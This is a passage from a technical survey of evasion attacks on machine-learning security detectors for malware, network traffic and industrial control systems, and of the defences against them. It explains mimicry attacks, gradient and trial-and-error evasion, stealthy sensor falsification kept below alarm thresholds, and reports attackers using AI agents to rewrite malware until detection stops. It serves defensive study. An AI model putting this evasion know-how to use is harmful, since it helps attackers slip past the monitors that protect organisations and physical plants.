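The winning team, from Kaspersky, used fewer than five queries per point. They encoded each phishing page as a block of characters and mixed in passages from the Bible, which made the proportions of characters look more natural. This was a mimicry attack, much like the blending of network packets fifteen years earlier. The team in third place tried the home pages of popular websites until it found one that all seven models accepted, then hid the phishing pages inside it. CUJO AI's own testers had needed about 5,000 queries, even though they knew something about how the detectors worked.

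Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that knowledge of web pages mattered more than optimisation, and that the number of queries is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Of the top three teams, the winner submitted last, while the team with 608 queries submitted first and presumably spent less time. But the contest's rules penalised queries, so it does not prove that optimisation is useless. The Kaspersky team ruled out standard attack methods because it had to beat a score of 343. A criminal with a private copy of the detector would face no penalty for queries.

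Research papers rarely measure these costs. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacking or defending learned models at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) concludes that most defences of network detectors against gradient attacks require a lot of resources and achieve little.

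### Attack trees and daily retraining

elShehaby and Matrawy made a more detailed sceptical case in the March 2026 version of *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They drew an attack tree, a diagram that breaks a goal down into the conditions an attacker has to meet. At some branches the attacker needs every condition, and at others any one will do.

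Suppose a gradient-based attack requires the attacker to keep the traffic working, guess the features and obtain a good copy of the model, with independent chances of 80%, 50% and 10%. The chance of meeting all three conditions is 4%. If the attacker can also try blind changes, with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one route works rises to about 33%. Nearly all of that chance comes from the blind changes, so an attack tree with many improbable branches gives little reassurance if one branch is easy.

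elShehaby and Matrawy did not assign probabilities, but they identified three branches that might be practical: blind changes, indirect observation of the detector, and a surrogate trained on similar data. All three have the drawbacks described earlier. Even so, they say that attacks along these lines could be "lethal" to a NIDS.

They also tested whether routine retraining would make an attack less effective. Using a public 2018 dataset with separate recordings for each day, they retrained three models daily on a mixture of old and new data. The attacker knew everything about the first day's model and could alter feature lists directly. The researchers used that model's gradients to attack it and its successors on the next two days.

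Accuracy fell sharply on the first day, to as low as 15% for one model. After one day of retraining, it was back above 90% for every model and every attack. But accuracy is misleading here, because the researchers altered the harmless flows in the test set as well as the malicious ones, which no attacker would do. The share of altered malicious flows that each model still detected is a better measure of evasion, and the table gives it for projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps.

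| Model | Before the attack | Current gradients | Gradients one day old | Gradients two days old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 100% | 50% | 90% | 86% |
| Convolutional network | 100% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The convolutional network's accuracy had dropped to 58% on the first day, but it detected 92% of the attacks. Most of its errors were false alarms on altered harmless flows. The ordinary neural network recovered less than its accuracy suggests. Before the attack it missed almost nothing, but after two rounds of retraining it still missed about one altered attack in seven.

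The support vector machine went from detecting none of the altered attacks to detecting all of them overnight. This is surprising for a linear model, because its gradient is its list of weights, and retraining on partly the same data would normally leave many weights similar. The result may depend on details of this dataset.

The experiment covered only that one dataset and three consecutive days, and the attacker never updated the gradients. An attacker who could obtain the model once might obtain it again. elShehaby and Matrawy acknowledge that an update can also make a model miss an input it used to catch. Their result supports only the claim that an attack tuned closely to one version of a model may not last.

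### What the lack of incidents proves

The sceptics' strongest assumption is that attackers cannot obtain the model. This is reasonable for a detector that an organisation builds and keeps private. It was false for Gmail's file sorter, whose parameters anyone could download, and it is doubtful for anti-virus products that run their models on customers' computers.

The lack of recorded incidents is also weak evidence. A file that evades detection raises no alert, and if somebody finds it later, nothing in it shows whether its maker used gradients, random changes or a good guess. If investigators recognised and reported 2% of attacks that used gradients, there would be about a two-thirds chance that twenty such attacks left no record. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this point in their conference poster, where they call for better forensic methods and acknowledge that attackers may compute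 gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

The title of their paper also overstates the disagreement. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked the Gmail component, reply that an attacker who doesn't use gradients could make random changes, test them and keep the best. Gradients make that search more efficient, but the weakness in the model exists either way. The sceptics agree that attackers fool deployed detectors without gradients. They dispute whether defenders should spend money on stopping the mathematical attacks that dominate the research.

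Trial and error takes labour, however, and part of the sceptical argument depends on that labour being substantial. The same poster quotes a practitioner's view that the optimisation takes little effort, but that building a tool to produce varied attacks with no obvious feature in common takes a lot. Software that writes and tests code could reduce that effort.

### Malware that AI agents rewrite

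Antipov (2026) described attackers whose AI agents noticed when a security product detected their malware, changed the parts responsible and sent it out again. The story appeared on a Russian-language news site on 24 September 2026 under the headline *Касперский нашёл вредонос? ИИ перепишет его и попробует снова* (roughly, "Kaspersky found the malware? AI will rewrite it and try again"). The headline's reference to Kaspersky has no support, because Antipov writes that nobody has named the product.

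Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an espionage group whose methods are consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state-linked actor. The group's AI agents monitored whether security products detected its tools. When a tool was detected, the agents modified and rebuilt it until the products no longer flagged it. The group then prepared the new version for live operations. People stepped in mainly to adjust the automated workflows.

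This is trial and error, and there is no sign that the attackers use gradients. Suppose each rebuilt version has a 20% chance of passing the detector, so the attacker needs five attempts on average. A programmer who takes eight hours per attempt would then spend an average of 40 hours, while an AI agent that takes ten minutes per attempt would spend 50 minutes.

Anthropic argues that such automation puts the burden back on defenders, because "at least in theory" an attacker could replace malware faster than vendors can issue new detections. The qualification matters because Anthropic does not report how many times the malware was rebuilt, how long each rebuild took or how often the new versions survived on victims' machines. It also does not say whether the products that flagged the malware used signatures, learned models or both. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases,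 which are not typical misuse. Still, the company could observe the group's use of Claude directly, so its account is much better evidence than a prediction about what attackers might do.

*The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (McBroom, 2026) examines 405 malware samples with some link to AI, collected by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Some samples imitated an AI brand, while others contained code written by a language model or let a model choose their next action. Only 12 of the samples (3%) appeared on customers' computers running the company's endpoint product. The rest were found only in sandboxes and on VirusTotal, and many were demonstrations or tests by researchers.

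McBroom reports that Palo Alto Networks' products blocked every sample directed at a customer, and that AI changes how attackers write malware but not how it runs. The company sells those products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. Its records also cannot include malware that its products did not detect.

The two accounts are compatible because Unit 42 looked for samples with a recognisable link to AI, and malware that an agent has rewritten may contain no trace of the agent. Unit 42's figures are therefore good evidence that most publicly visible AI malware is experimental, but poor evidence of how many attackers use AI to revise ordinary malware.

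### What evasion costs compared with the alternatives

An attacker who wants a company's data can evade its detectors, but can also log in with a stolen password or disable the detector. If success is worth V, an option with a chance of success p and a cost C has an expected profit of

pV − C.

For example, suppose the data are worth $100,000 to the attacker.

| Option | Chance of success | Cost | Expected profit |
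|---|---|---|---|
| Evade the detector | 60% | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Use stolen credentials | 40% | $2,000 | $38,000 |
| Disable the detector | 45% | $10,000 | $35,000 |

Evasion is the attack most likely to succeed here, but a rational attacker would use stolen credentials instead. Logging in with a stolen password gives a malware classifier no file to examine, and the login may look like any other to a network detector. An anomaly detector could still flag what the intruder does next, such as an unusually large download.

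Anthropic reports that most intrusions by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, began with compromised credentials. In one case, the attackers went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

Other groups interfered with the security software itself. Some of the Russian group's malware froze security updates on infected machines to keep new signatures from arriving. This can take less work than rewriting the malware each time a vendor adds a signature. A group of Chinese-speaking operators focused on finding flaws in a major security product and confirmed several previously unknown ones in its own laboratory. Such research takes considerable resources, but the flaws might work against every customer of the product.

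Attackers can also combine the options. The Russian group rewrote its malware to avoid detection, froze updates, and relied mainly on tricking people into approving access to their email accounts. Anthropic selected these cases for their novelty, so they show which options attackers have chosen but not how often.

Evasion becomes more profitable when an attacker can reuse the work. If the $30,000 in the example pays for a tool that works equally well against ten similar victims, evasion costs $3,000 per victim and its expected profit rises to $57,000, well above that of stolen credentials. Automation that cut the cost of a single attack to $3,000 would have the same effect. Doubling the cost of the reusable tool would only lower the profit to $54,000 per victim. A defence that forced the attacker to start again for each victim would lower it to $30,000, making stolen credentials the better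 choice again.

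## Defences and what they cost

A defence can succeed by making evasion less attractive than the attacker's alternatives, but it also has drawbacks for the defender. A hardened model may miss more ordinary malware, flag more harmless files, or use more computing power and more of the analysts' time. These drawbacks are easier to measure than the benefit, because defenders can count false alarms on harmless files, but a low evasion rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

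### Training on altered examples

Adversarial training adds altered malicious inputs to the training set with their correct labels. In general form, the defender looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

Here x is a training input with label y, Δ(x) is the set of altered versions that the defender thinks an attacker could make, f_θ is the model with parameters θ, L is the training loss, and E is the average over the training set. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the most damaging alteration, and the outer minimum is the defender's choice of θ in response. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for real programs, so defenders run an attack, add the altered inputs it produces to the training data, and retrain.

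In the toy malware classifier, a malicious program with all three malicious and all four harmless features scored −0.3 and passed. Suppose that retraining on this program moves each of the four harmless weights 0.1 closer to zero. The program now scores 0.1, and the classifier flags it. But harmless programs with these features also move closer to being flagged. One with the malicious feature of weight 1.2 and the harmless features of weight −0.7, −0.9 and −0.4 goes from −1.8 to −1.5.

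The attacker can then search again. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of one round of retraining and several. It treats the contest as bilevel optimisation, in which one optimisation problem is nested inside another. The attacker was MAB-Malware, and the detectors were random forests using the 2018 EMBER features, trained separately for three malware families. Repeated retraining continued for three to five rounds, until the attack found few or no new evasive files.

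| Malware family | Evasion rate, ordinary training | After one round | After repeated rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

One round nearly stopped the attack on the Mokes detector but had almost no effect on the attack against DCRat's, which produced 155 evasive files in each of three rounds before it stopped succeeding. This suggests that the attack had several separate ways to evade the DCRat detector. Accuracy on unaltered files did not fall, and for Strab it rose from 90% to 98%.

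The experiment was small, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples per family. The percentages fit test sets of about 50 malicious files each, and a defence that failed against 5% of attacks would still stop all 50 about 8% of the time. Jurečková and colleagues also report that the average number of queries needed to evade the Strab detector rose from 31 to 3,118. But the attack's 1.9% success rate is one file in 53, so the higher average seems to be based on a single success. The final test also used the same attack that had generated the training examples.

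In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested hardened models against an attack that the models had not been trained on. REPLICANT alters Android malware by transplanting code from harmless apps, as Pierazzi and colleagues did, but uses reinforcement learning to develop a general policy. The policy uses an app's current features to select which piece of code to add next and when to query the detector. It is trained on a surrogate model and receives only verdicts from the real target. Given 20 queries per app, it evaded detection 78.8% of the time, averaged over 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. Apps altered to fool the surrogate and then sent to the target without further changes evaded detection only 43.3% of the time.

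The researchers hardened seven classifiers over 15 rounds of training. In each round, they trained a new REPLICANT attacker with full knowledge against the current classifier, then trained the classifier on every evasive app the attacker had found. The hardened classifiers let through 9.9% of apps altered by REPLICANT and 16.3% of those altered by Pierazzi's attack, which always adds the piece of code that lowers the score most. Classifiers trained on Pierazzi's attack instead let through far more, 62.4% of apps altered by REPLICANT and 35.6% of those altered by Pierazzi's attack. Pierazzi's attack is so predictable that its examples cover few of the ways an attacker could evade detection.

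Hardening with REPLICANT lowered the classifiers' average F1 score in the first month from 80.4% to 74.8%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of alerts that are correct and the share of malware caught. The protection was also uneven, with one classifier still missing 51% of the apps altered by Pierazzi's attack.

The larger weakness is that Δ(x) contains only the alterations the defender thought of. McFadden and colleagues repeated the training with half of the available code pieces. Attacks succeeded 8.7% of the time when the attacker was limited to the same half, and 91.3% when the attacker had the full set. An attacker can collect new code from any harmless app, so a defender who trains once should expect the protection to weaken over time.

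### Keeping a hardened model up to date

Concept drift forces defenders to retrain anyway. Routine retraining made old attacks less effective in the network experiment described earlier, but it can also undo adversarial training. McFadden and colleagues followed their Android classifiers for three years. They updated some of them each month with 400 newly labelled apps, the ones the classifier was least sure about.

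| How the defender maintained the classifier | Average F1 | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no updates | 26.7% | 99.9% |
| Ordinary training, ordinary updates | 49.8% | 98.2% |
| Adversarial training, no updates | 29.5% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary updates | 47.9% | 19.4% |
| Updates that included newly altered apps | 49.0% | 0.6% |

Ordinary updates restored most of the hardened classifiers' accuracy but raised the evasion rate from 0.1% to 19.4%. Training on new apps helped the classifiers recognise current software but not resist evasion. Adding one round of attack and retraining to each update avoided this problem, but that work had to be repeated every month.

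The attackers in this table learned their policies at the start and never adapted, which probably explains why the 0.1% evasion rate is so far below the 9.9% that new attackers achieved against hardened classifiers. The table shows that updates can weaken a defence against old attacks, but not that monthly hardening would hold off an attacker who also practised every month.

### Scores that additions cannot lower

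Many attacks on malware classifiers only add content. A defender can rule them out with a monotone model, whose score never falls when a feature is added. If the model flags a program, the program's score is already above the threshold, and additions can't lower it, so the program stays flagged.

- Because the model is monotone, f(x′) ≥ f(x).
- Because f(x) > t, it follows that f(x′) > t, and the model still flags the program.

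The guarantee holds however much the attacker adds and however much the attacker knows. No adversarial training can offer that.

The defender can make the toy classifier monotone by setting its four negative weights to zero. The malicious program then scores 2.5 whatever the attacker adds. But the score of the harmless app with one malicious feature of weight 1.2 and three harmless ones rises from −1.8 to 0.2, so the classifier flags it. Raising the threshold to 0.3 would clear the app, but it would also clear any malware whose only malicious feature is that one, because the classifier now ignores the features that distinguished the two.

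Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, proved that the same approach works for any set of alterations, none of which can lower a feature. They also proved a converse, that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one applied to suitably transformed features. Monotone models therefore need not be less accurate in principle, but the proof doesn't give a way to find the transformation.

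The condition that additions to a file cannot lower any feature matters in practice. The EMBER features include the proportions of different bytes, which additions can lower. Gimenez and colleagues trained monotone decision trees on EMBER features, and the trees resisted attacks on 73.5% of malicious files. Ordinary trees of the same type resisted attacks on 75%, so the constraint did not improve resistance.

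*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) presents MalSets, a monotone Android detector designed to reduce the loss of accuracy. MalSets turns each feature of an app, such as a permission or a web address, into a list of non-negative numbers. It keeps only the largest number in each position across all the app's features, then combines these maxima using non-negative weights.

Suppose a harmless app has ten slightly suspicious features worth 0.2 each, and a malicious app has one very suspicious feature worth 1.5. A monotone model that adds the values scores the harmless app 2.0 and the malicious one 1.5. Taking the maximum instead gives 0.2 and 1.5, which correctly ranks the malicious app as more suspicious. MalSets can also use features that were not in its training data, because a text model converts their names into numbers. In the data used to evaluate it, 85% of the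 distinct features in the test period had never occurred in the training year.

The detectors were trained on apps from 2021, updated monthly, and tested on 30 months of later apps. An attacker could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code to each malicious app. The evasion rates below are for a white-box attack on the versions without the monotonicity constraint. Every attack on the monotone versions failed.

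| Detector | F1 without constraint | Evasion rate without constraint | F1 when monotone |
|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN (linear) | 30.5% | 100% | 23.6% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1% | 100% | 23.9% |
| Neural network on DREBIN features | 37.5% | 100% | 13.1% |
| MalSets | 48.1% | 96.5% | 38.4% |

The monotone constraint lowered MalSets' F1 by a fifth, a smaller share than the other monotone detectors lost, and MalSets still beat most of the unconstrained detectors. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. Herzog and colleagues also simulated an attacker who altered every malicious app, and they included the altered apps in the monthly updates. The unconstrained version of MalSets learned from these apps, and its F1 fell to between 30.3% and 36.7%, while the monotone version stayed at 38.4%. The constraint therefore lowers F1 by about 10 points when nobody attacks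 and raises it by roughly 2 to 8 points when every malicious app is an attack.

An attacker can still evade a monotone classifier by removing or rewriting malicious features. If rewriting removes the toy program's features of weight 1.2 and 1.5, the score drops from 2.5 to −0.2 and the classifier labels the program benign. Herzog and colleagues excluded such changes from their tests and note that monotone models can also be vulnerable to poisoned training data.

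### Features that are hard to alter

Defenders can also drop the features that attackers find easiest to change. Gimenez and colleagues selected 40 features of Windows programs by hand, such as the number of sections and signs of a removed digital signature. An attacker who has only the compiled program would find most of these hard to lower. The researchers compared this with automatic selection, which kept only features that no alteration had lowered in a set of 1,033 altered files.

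The ERDALT framework learns to combine features that attackers can easily manipulate into more robust ones. Suppose malware can replace one Windows function for creating files with an equivalent one. The swap changes the count of each function but not their sum, so a model can safely use the sum.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random harmless one. The last column is the share of malicious files for which all the attacks failed.

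| Defence | Model | Area under the curve | Resisted all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all EMBER features) | Random forest | 96.2% | 81.0% |
| 40 features chosen by hand | Random forest | 94.6% | 98.5% |
| 40 features chosen by hand | Monotone neural network | 69.0% | 100% |
| Features selected automatically | Random forest | 95.2% | 100% |
| ERDALT | Neural network | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Adversarial training of a random forest did about as well, resisting roughly 95% of attacks with an area under the curve of 97.6%. Automatic selection stopped every attack and lowered the area under the curve by one percentage point. But this measure averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use, so a one-point difference can hide a large one at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The tests used existing attack tools on 200 files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. A new kind of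 alteration could lower a feature that the 1,033 examples had not lowered.

### Voting over damaged copies

Randomised smoothing offers a guarantee against removals and replacements as well as additions, as long as the attacker makes only a few changes. The detector makes many copies of a file, deletes bytes from each at random, classifies all the copies and takes a vote. An attacker who changes a few bytes affects only the copies in which some of those bytes survive.

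A simplified version of the argument shows how this becomes a proof. Suppose the detector deletes each byte with probability p, a share μ of the copies of a malicious file vote "malicious", and the attacker replaces r bytes. All of the replaced bytes disappear from a share pʳ of the copies, which then look just like damaged copies of the original file. Even if all the other copies vote "harmless", the malicious share is at least

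μ − (1 − pʳ).

The verdict therefore cannot change while this exceeds one half. If μ is 95% and p is 99%, the detector can certify the verdict against the replacement of any 59 bytes. If p is 90%, the number falls to 5.

*RS-Del* (2023) derives certificates of this kind for edit distance, the number of bytes an attacker must insert, delete or replace to turn one file into another. A certificate of radius r guarantees the same verdict for every file within r edits of the original. Edit distance suits programs because inserting one byte counts as a single edit, even though it shifts all the bytes after it.

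A related method masks bytes instead of deleting them, for example by showing the model one block of the file at a time and taking a majority vote. If the model labels 70 of 100 blocks malicious, an attacker has to change at least 20 of those labels to remove the majority. This works against replaced bytes, but an insertion could shift the contents of every later block.

When smoothing is used with p at 99%, each copy of a 200-kilobyte program keeps only about 2 kilobytes, in scattered fragments, and the model has to recognise malware from those. Smoothing also takes more computation, because the detector must classify hundreds or thousands of copies of each file. Since these are only a sample of the possible copies, the vote needs a statistical margin. Gimenez and colleagues write that smoothing significantly lowers the accuracy of Windows malware detectors.

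The certificate also covers little of what attackers do to programs. GAMMA typically adds hundreds of kilobytes, and 59 bytes is about 0.03% of a 200-kilobyte file. NetMasquerade likewise got past a certified network detector with changes that the detector's certificate did not cover.

### Looking for signs of alteration

A defender can add a second detector that looks for traces of an attack instead of hardening the main one. Bunzel and Siwakoti built two such detectors for the PANDA attack, which changes only the time between packets. One measures how much of the main autoencoder's reconstruction error comes from the timing columns of the packet image and raises an alarm if the share reaches 16%. The other is a small separate autoencoder that looks only at timing.

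The first check missed 111 of 39,058 altered samples and raised 2 false alarms on the same number of unaltered ones. The second missed 19 of 1,342 and raised 1 false alarm. These error rates are very low, but neither test closely resembles a real attack. The first check examined altered images in memory, not packets. The second examined saved packets, which had already lost most of their evasive effect, so the original detector might have caught them without the check.

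Results also varied by device. For one brand of smart light bulb, the first check caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service scans. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker did not know about either check. They acknowledge that an attacker who knew about them could change something other than timing, such as packet lengths.

Drift detectors find inputs unlike the training data so that analysts can examine them and correct the classifier. They might also catch altered malware, though they were not designed to. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, attacked two drift detectors, CADE and Transcendent, together with a neural-network malware classifier. An attack succeeded only if the malicious file passed the classifier and was not among the 500 files the drift detector ranked as most unusual.

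The attacker knew a tenth of the training data and could only increase feature values. For Windows programs, the attacker could change only 17 of 2,381 features. Against the classifier alone, the share of malware that evaded detection rose from 78% with the smallest limit on changes to 100% with the largest. Against the classifier and CADE together, success fell when the changes became very large.

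To see why, suppose malicious files cluster around 0 on a number line, harmless ones cluster around 10, and the classifier's boundary is at 5. An altered malicious file at 10 passes the classifier and looks typical. One at 20 passes even more easily, but it is 10 away from the nearest cluster, and CADE measures that distance. Transcendent instead measures the distance from the boundary, so it can classify the file at 20 as clearly harmless. In the experiment, large changes that got files past the classifier could also get them past Transcendent.

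To evade CADE, an attacker must make malware resemble ordinary harmless files, which is the old problem of mimicry. As the changes grew, attacks aimed at the centre of the harmless cluster held up better against CADE than attacks aimed only at fooling the classifier. CADE also makes work for the defender, since analysts had to inspect 500 of the month's 6,212 files, or about 8%. Yang, Lie and Papernot changed only feature lists, so their results don't show whether an attacker could make the same changes to working malware.

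### Smaller networks and missing gradients

Compared with these defences, using a smaller model has almost no downside. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* compares about 2,200 configurations of neural networks that classify network flows. The recommended configuration has a single hidden layer, about 30 features instead of 123, and ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input. It reached an F1 of 99.5% on unaltered traffic and trained in about 8 seconds, while the deepest networks took more than 30.

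Under the strongest attacks in the comparison, fewer than 30% of altered flows fooled this network. More than 50% fooled deeper ReLU networks that used all the features, even after adversarial training. Cutting the features further, to only 12, made some networks easier to fool, because a small change was bound to affect an important one.

The paper attributes the benefit of ReLU to gradient masking, meaning that units stuck at zero have no slope for the attacker to follow. If that is right, the attacks may have failed for lack of a useful gradient rather than because evasive inputs were rare. This should worry a defender, because a better search might succeed. In the PDF experiment described earlier, neural networks looked robust for the same reason until Biggio and colleagues improved the search.

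### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack takes the defence into account. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had accepted that year. The defences' designers claimed that they would withstand an attacker with full knowledge, but offered no proof. Seven of the defences depended on hiding or distorting the gradient. Adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, under the conditions that each defence's designers had chosen.

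Some of the defences included a step with no useful slope. Suppose a detector rounds a feature to the nearest whole number and then multiplies the result by −0.5 to get a score. At 2.3 the slope is zero, because a tiny change in the feature doesn't change the rounded value. The attacker can still run the real detector but compute the slope as if the rounding were absent. This gives −0.5, so the attacker increases the feature, and the score drops once the feature passes 2.5. Other defences changed each input at random, and the attackers averaged the slope over many random changes.

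Two defences did not rely on hidden gradients, and both used adversarial training. The better one, from Mądry and colleagues, still classified 47% of attacked images correctly. This is far from safe, but they had not overstated the defence's robustness.

Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defence only makes evasive inputs harder for an attack to find, without removing them. A one-step attack may succeed more often than one that takes many steps, or random guessing may find evasive inputs that gradient-based attacks miss. The success rate may also stop rising when the attacker is allowed larger changes. This can also happen with a monotone detector when the attacker can only add features, but in that case the cause is the proven fact that adding features cannot lower the detector's score.

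Similarly, in the REPLICANT experiments, Pierazzi's attack, guided by the scores of a closely matched surrogate, evaded the DRMD detector only 25% of the time. REPLICANT, which did not rely on those scores, evaded it 90% of the time. Testing DRMD with Pierazzi's attack alone would have made it seem fairly robust.

The newer defences have faced very different tests.

| Defence | Hardest test | Did the attacker adapt to the defence? |
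|---|---|---|
| Repeated training, Jurečková and colleagues | MAB-Malware searching against the final model | Yes, but with the same attack used in training |
| Training with REPLICANT, McFadden and colleagues | New attackers with full knowledge and unfamiliar code | Yes |
| Monthly updates with altered apps, McFadden and colleagues | Attackers trained before the updates | No |
| MalSets, Herzog and colleagues | White-box attack rewritten to suit the model | Yes, using additions only |
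| Feature selection and ERDALT, Gimenez and colleagues | Eight existing attacks with a time limit | Only by querying the model |
| Timing checks, Bunzel and Siwakoti | PANDA in its original form | No |
| CADE and Transcendent, attacked by Yang, Lie and Papernot | Changes aimed at the harmless cluster | Partly, using a surrogate |
| Small ReLU network | Standard gradient attacks with full knowledge | No |

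Google's key-based scrambling for Gmail also faced attackers who knew the method, though not the key. Among the defences in the table, MalSets and the classifiers trained with REPLICANT faced the most capable attackers, but those attackers could only add code. Herzog and colleagues say that removing malicious features without breaking the malware is an open problem, and an attacker who solved it could evade both defences.

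## Detectors that guard physical systems

If a detector misses an attack on an office network, the company may lose data or money, but a missed attack on a water plant, power grid, vehicle or hospital can injure people. False alarms are also more dangerous there if the system responds to them automatically, because shutting down a pump or disconnecting a patient's monitor can do as much harm as an attack.

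Erba and colleagues point out that new security features in industrial plants must work with decades-old devices that cannot encrypt messages or check who sent them. An intruder on the plant's network can therefore often read sensor values and replace them. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) estimates that plants take about ten years to adopt new control technology because their owners wait for others to prove it. Some attackers are states with the resources to study a single plant in detail, so it is less safe to assume that the attacker knows little about the detector.

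### Comparing readings with a model of the process

In an industrial control system, sensors report measurements to a controller, a small computer that sends commands to pumps, valves and motors. A detector can use the readings and commands to predict the next reading, because the process has to obey the laws of physics. Engineers either derive the prediction from equations or fit a model to recorded data. The difference between the reading y and the prediction ŷ at step k is called the residual:

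rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ.

For a water tank, the predicted change in level is the net volume of water added divided by the area of the tank's base. If a tank with a base of 10 square metres gains 0.1 cubic metres in a minute, its level should rise by 10 mm. A reported rise of 13 mm leaves a residual of 3 mm.

The simplest test raises an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a threshold. Suppose readings arrive once a minute and the threshold is 2 mm, to allow for waves and sensor noise. An attacker who controls the sensor's messages can report a level 2 mm below the prediction every minute. The detector starts each prediction from the last reported level, so the errors add up. After an hour the reported level is 120 mm too low, and the controller keeps filling the tank because of it, but no alarm has sounded. This is a mimicry attack on a very simple profile of normal behaviour.

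A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, also takes past residuals into account. It keeps a running total S:

S₀ = 0, Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − δ).

The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The constant δ is slightly larger than the average residual in normal operation, so ordinary noise does not build up. With δ at 0.5 mm and τ at 6 mm, a steady error of 2 mm adds 1.5 mm to S each minute and triggers an alarm in the fifth minute.

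An attacker who knows these settings can use smaller errors, but the false change over n minutes cannot exceed τ + δn without triggering an alarm. Over an hour, this limit is 36 mm, compared with 120 mm under the simpler test. Lowering δ or τ would tighten the limit further but cause more false alarms.

### How much harm an attacker can do undetected

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, used this limit to compare detectors. Their attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays below that threshold. Every detector's detection rate against this attacker is zero, so they measured how far the attacker could push a chosen quantity, such as the water level, per unit of time. They plotted this against the average time between false alarms, recalculating the attack for each threshold. The better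 detector allows less harm for the same average time between false alarms.

The time between false alarms is more informative than the false-positive rate because detectors make decisions at different intervals. At a rate of 0.1%, a detector that checks a reading every second raises a false alarm about every 17 minutes, while a detector that checks every 15 minutes raises one about every ten days.

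Urbina and colleagues ran experiments in a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. In one stage, the controller closed a tank's inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank overflowed at 1.1 metres. To cause a spill, the attacker had to make the reported level lag 0.3 metres behind the real one. In 20 undetected attacks lasting 40 minutes on average, the single-residual test allowed large spills unless its threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. CUSUM prevented all spills at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

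That is still more than eight false alarms a day for one tank, and a plant with a hundred such detectors would get over 800. The estimate is rough because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation.

In another attack, the attacker reported a falsely high pH so that the controller kept adding acid. Water with a pH below 5 damages the plant's filter membranes, pipes and sensors. The attacker could reach that level undetected in less than three minutes when the detector used a linear model of the process, but needed more than five minutes when it used the most detailed nonlinear model. With every model, the attacker could eventually push the pH below 5. The comparison used settings that produced a false alarm at least every two minutes or so, which no operator would accept.

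The team also recorded traffic at a working US water facility with more than 100 controllers, where many signals rose and fell together. Predicting a signal with the help of a closely related one constrained the attacker more than modelling the signal alone, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two.

The controller's design can also limit harm. In a simulated power grid, the controller had to keep the frequency near 60 hertz while an attacker manipulated the equipment that carried out its commands. A controller that responded only to the current error let the attacker hold the frequency away from its target. One that also responded to the accumulated error gradually cancelled the attack's effect. The frequency could still swing widely at first, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators. Responding to accumulated error did not reduce the lasting effect of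 false sensor readings.

CUSUM may not be the best test. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) simulates an attacker who learns a model of a fluoridation process, then alters the commands and readings together. CUSUM was sensitive to its settings, and it was less effective against gradual attacks than PASAD, a detector that looks for changes in the structure of a signal over time. This does not contradict the 2016 results, which compared CUSUM with a simpler test.

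### Hiding an attack by changing a few readings

Some detectors use an autoencoder to learn how a plant's readings normally vary together, so engineers do not have to write equations for every part of the plant. Erba and colleagues studied an attacker who has already disturbed the physical process and alters sensor readings to hide the effects. They used two water distribution datasets. BATADAL is a simulation with 43 sensor signals, recorded every 15 minutes. WADI comes from a real test plant in Singapore, with 82 signals recorded every second. Before any concealment, the detector flagged 60% of the time steps under attack in BATADAL and 68% in WADI, with a false-positive rate of 1% on both.

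The attacker had three methods. The first was to replay readings recorded on an earlier day. The second required full knowledge of the detector. The attacker found the reading with the largest reconstruction error, replaced it with the normal value that lowered the total error most, and repeated this until the detector accepted the readings. For the third, which needed no access to the detector, the attacker trained a separate autoencoder on recorded normal traffic and passed the abnormal readings through it to make them look more normal. The table shows the share of time steps under attack that the detector still flagged.

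| Data | Signals the attacker controls | Replay | Search with full knowledge | Attacker's own autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BATADAL (60% before) | All 43 | 0% | 14% | 14% |
| | 25 | 94% | 16% | 37% |
| | 4 | 68% | 35% | 49% |
| | Those of one controller | 36% | 34% | 34% |
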